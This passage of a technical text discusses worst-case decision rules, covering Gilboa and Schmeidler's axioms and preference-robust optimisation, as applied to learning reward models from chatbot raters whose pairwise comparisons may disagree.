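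A smaller C gives a less extreme rule. In the two-world example, suppose a developer is sure that world 1 has a probability of at least 0.2. The bold policy then has an expected preference of at least 0.54, so the developer would choose it over copying.

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which assumptions about a person's choices lead to the worst-case rule. Standard expected utility requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same payoff in every state. A copy of the rival is such an option, because it scores 1/2 under every preference function. Mixing with other options can change the order, because the third option may do well in the states where one of the two does badly. In the earlier example with two plausible models, a mixture of B and C had a higher worst-case score than either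 response alone. Someone who maximises an average over the models never does better with such a mixture than with the better of the two responses.

Preference-robust optimisation, which Armbruster and Delage developed in 2015, is closer to learning from comparisons. It assumes that the probabilities are known but the decision-maker's utility function is not. The method maximises the lowest expected utility over all functions that agree with the decision-maker's stated comparisons and with general assumptions, such as risk aversion. These assumptions play the same role as the class of candidate preference models. *Expected Utility with Multiple Priors* connects the two traditions with a model based on a set of utility functions. When the options are acts whose outcomes depend on the state, each function corresponds to expected utility under one probability distribution, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's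 rule is a special case of the model.

In its basic form, preference-robust optimisation treats every stated comparison as a strict constraint. This is reasonable when one careful person answers a few questions. But chatbot raters often disagree about the same pair of responses, and a single contradiction would mean that no utility function satisfies every constraint. The set of plausible preference models therefore has to allow for such disagreement.
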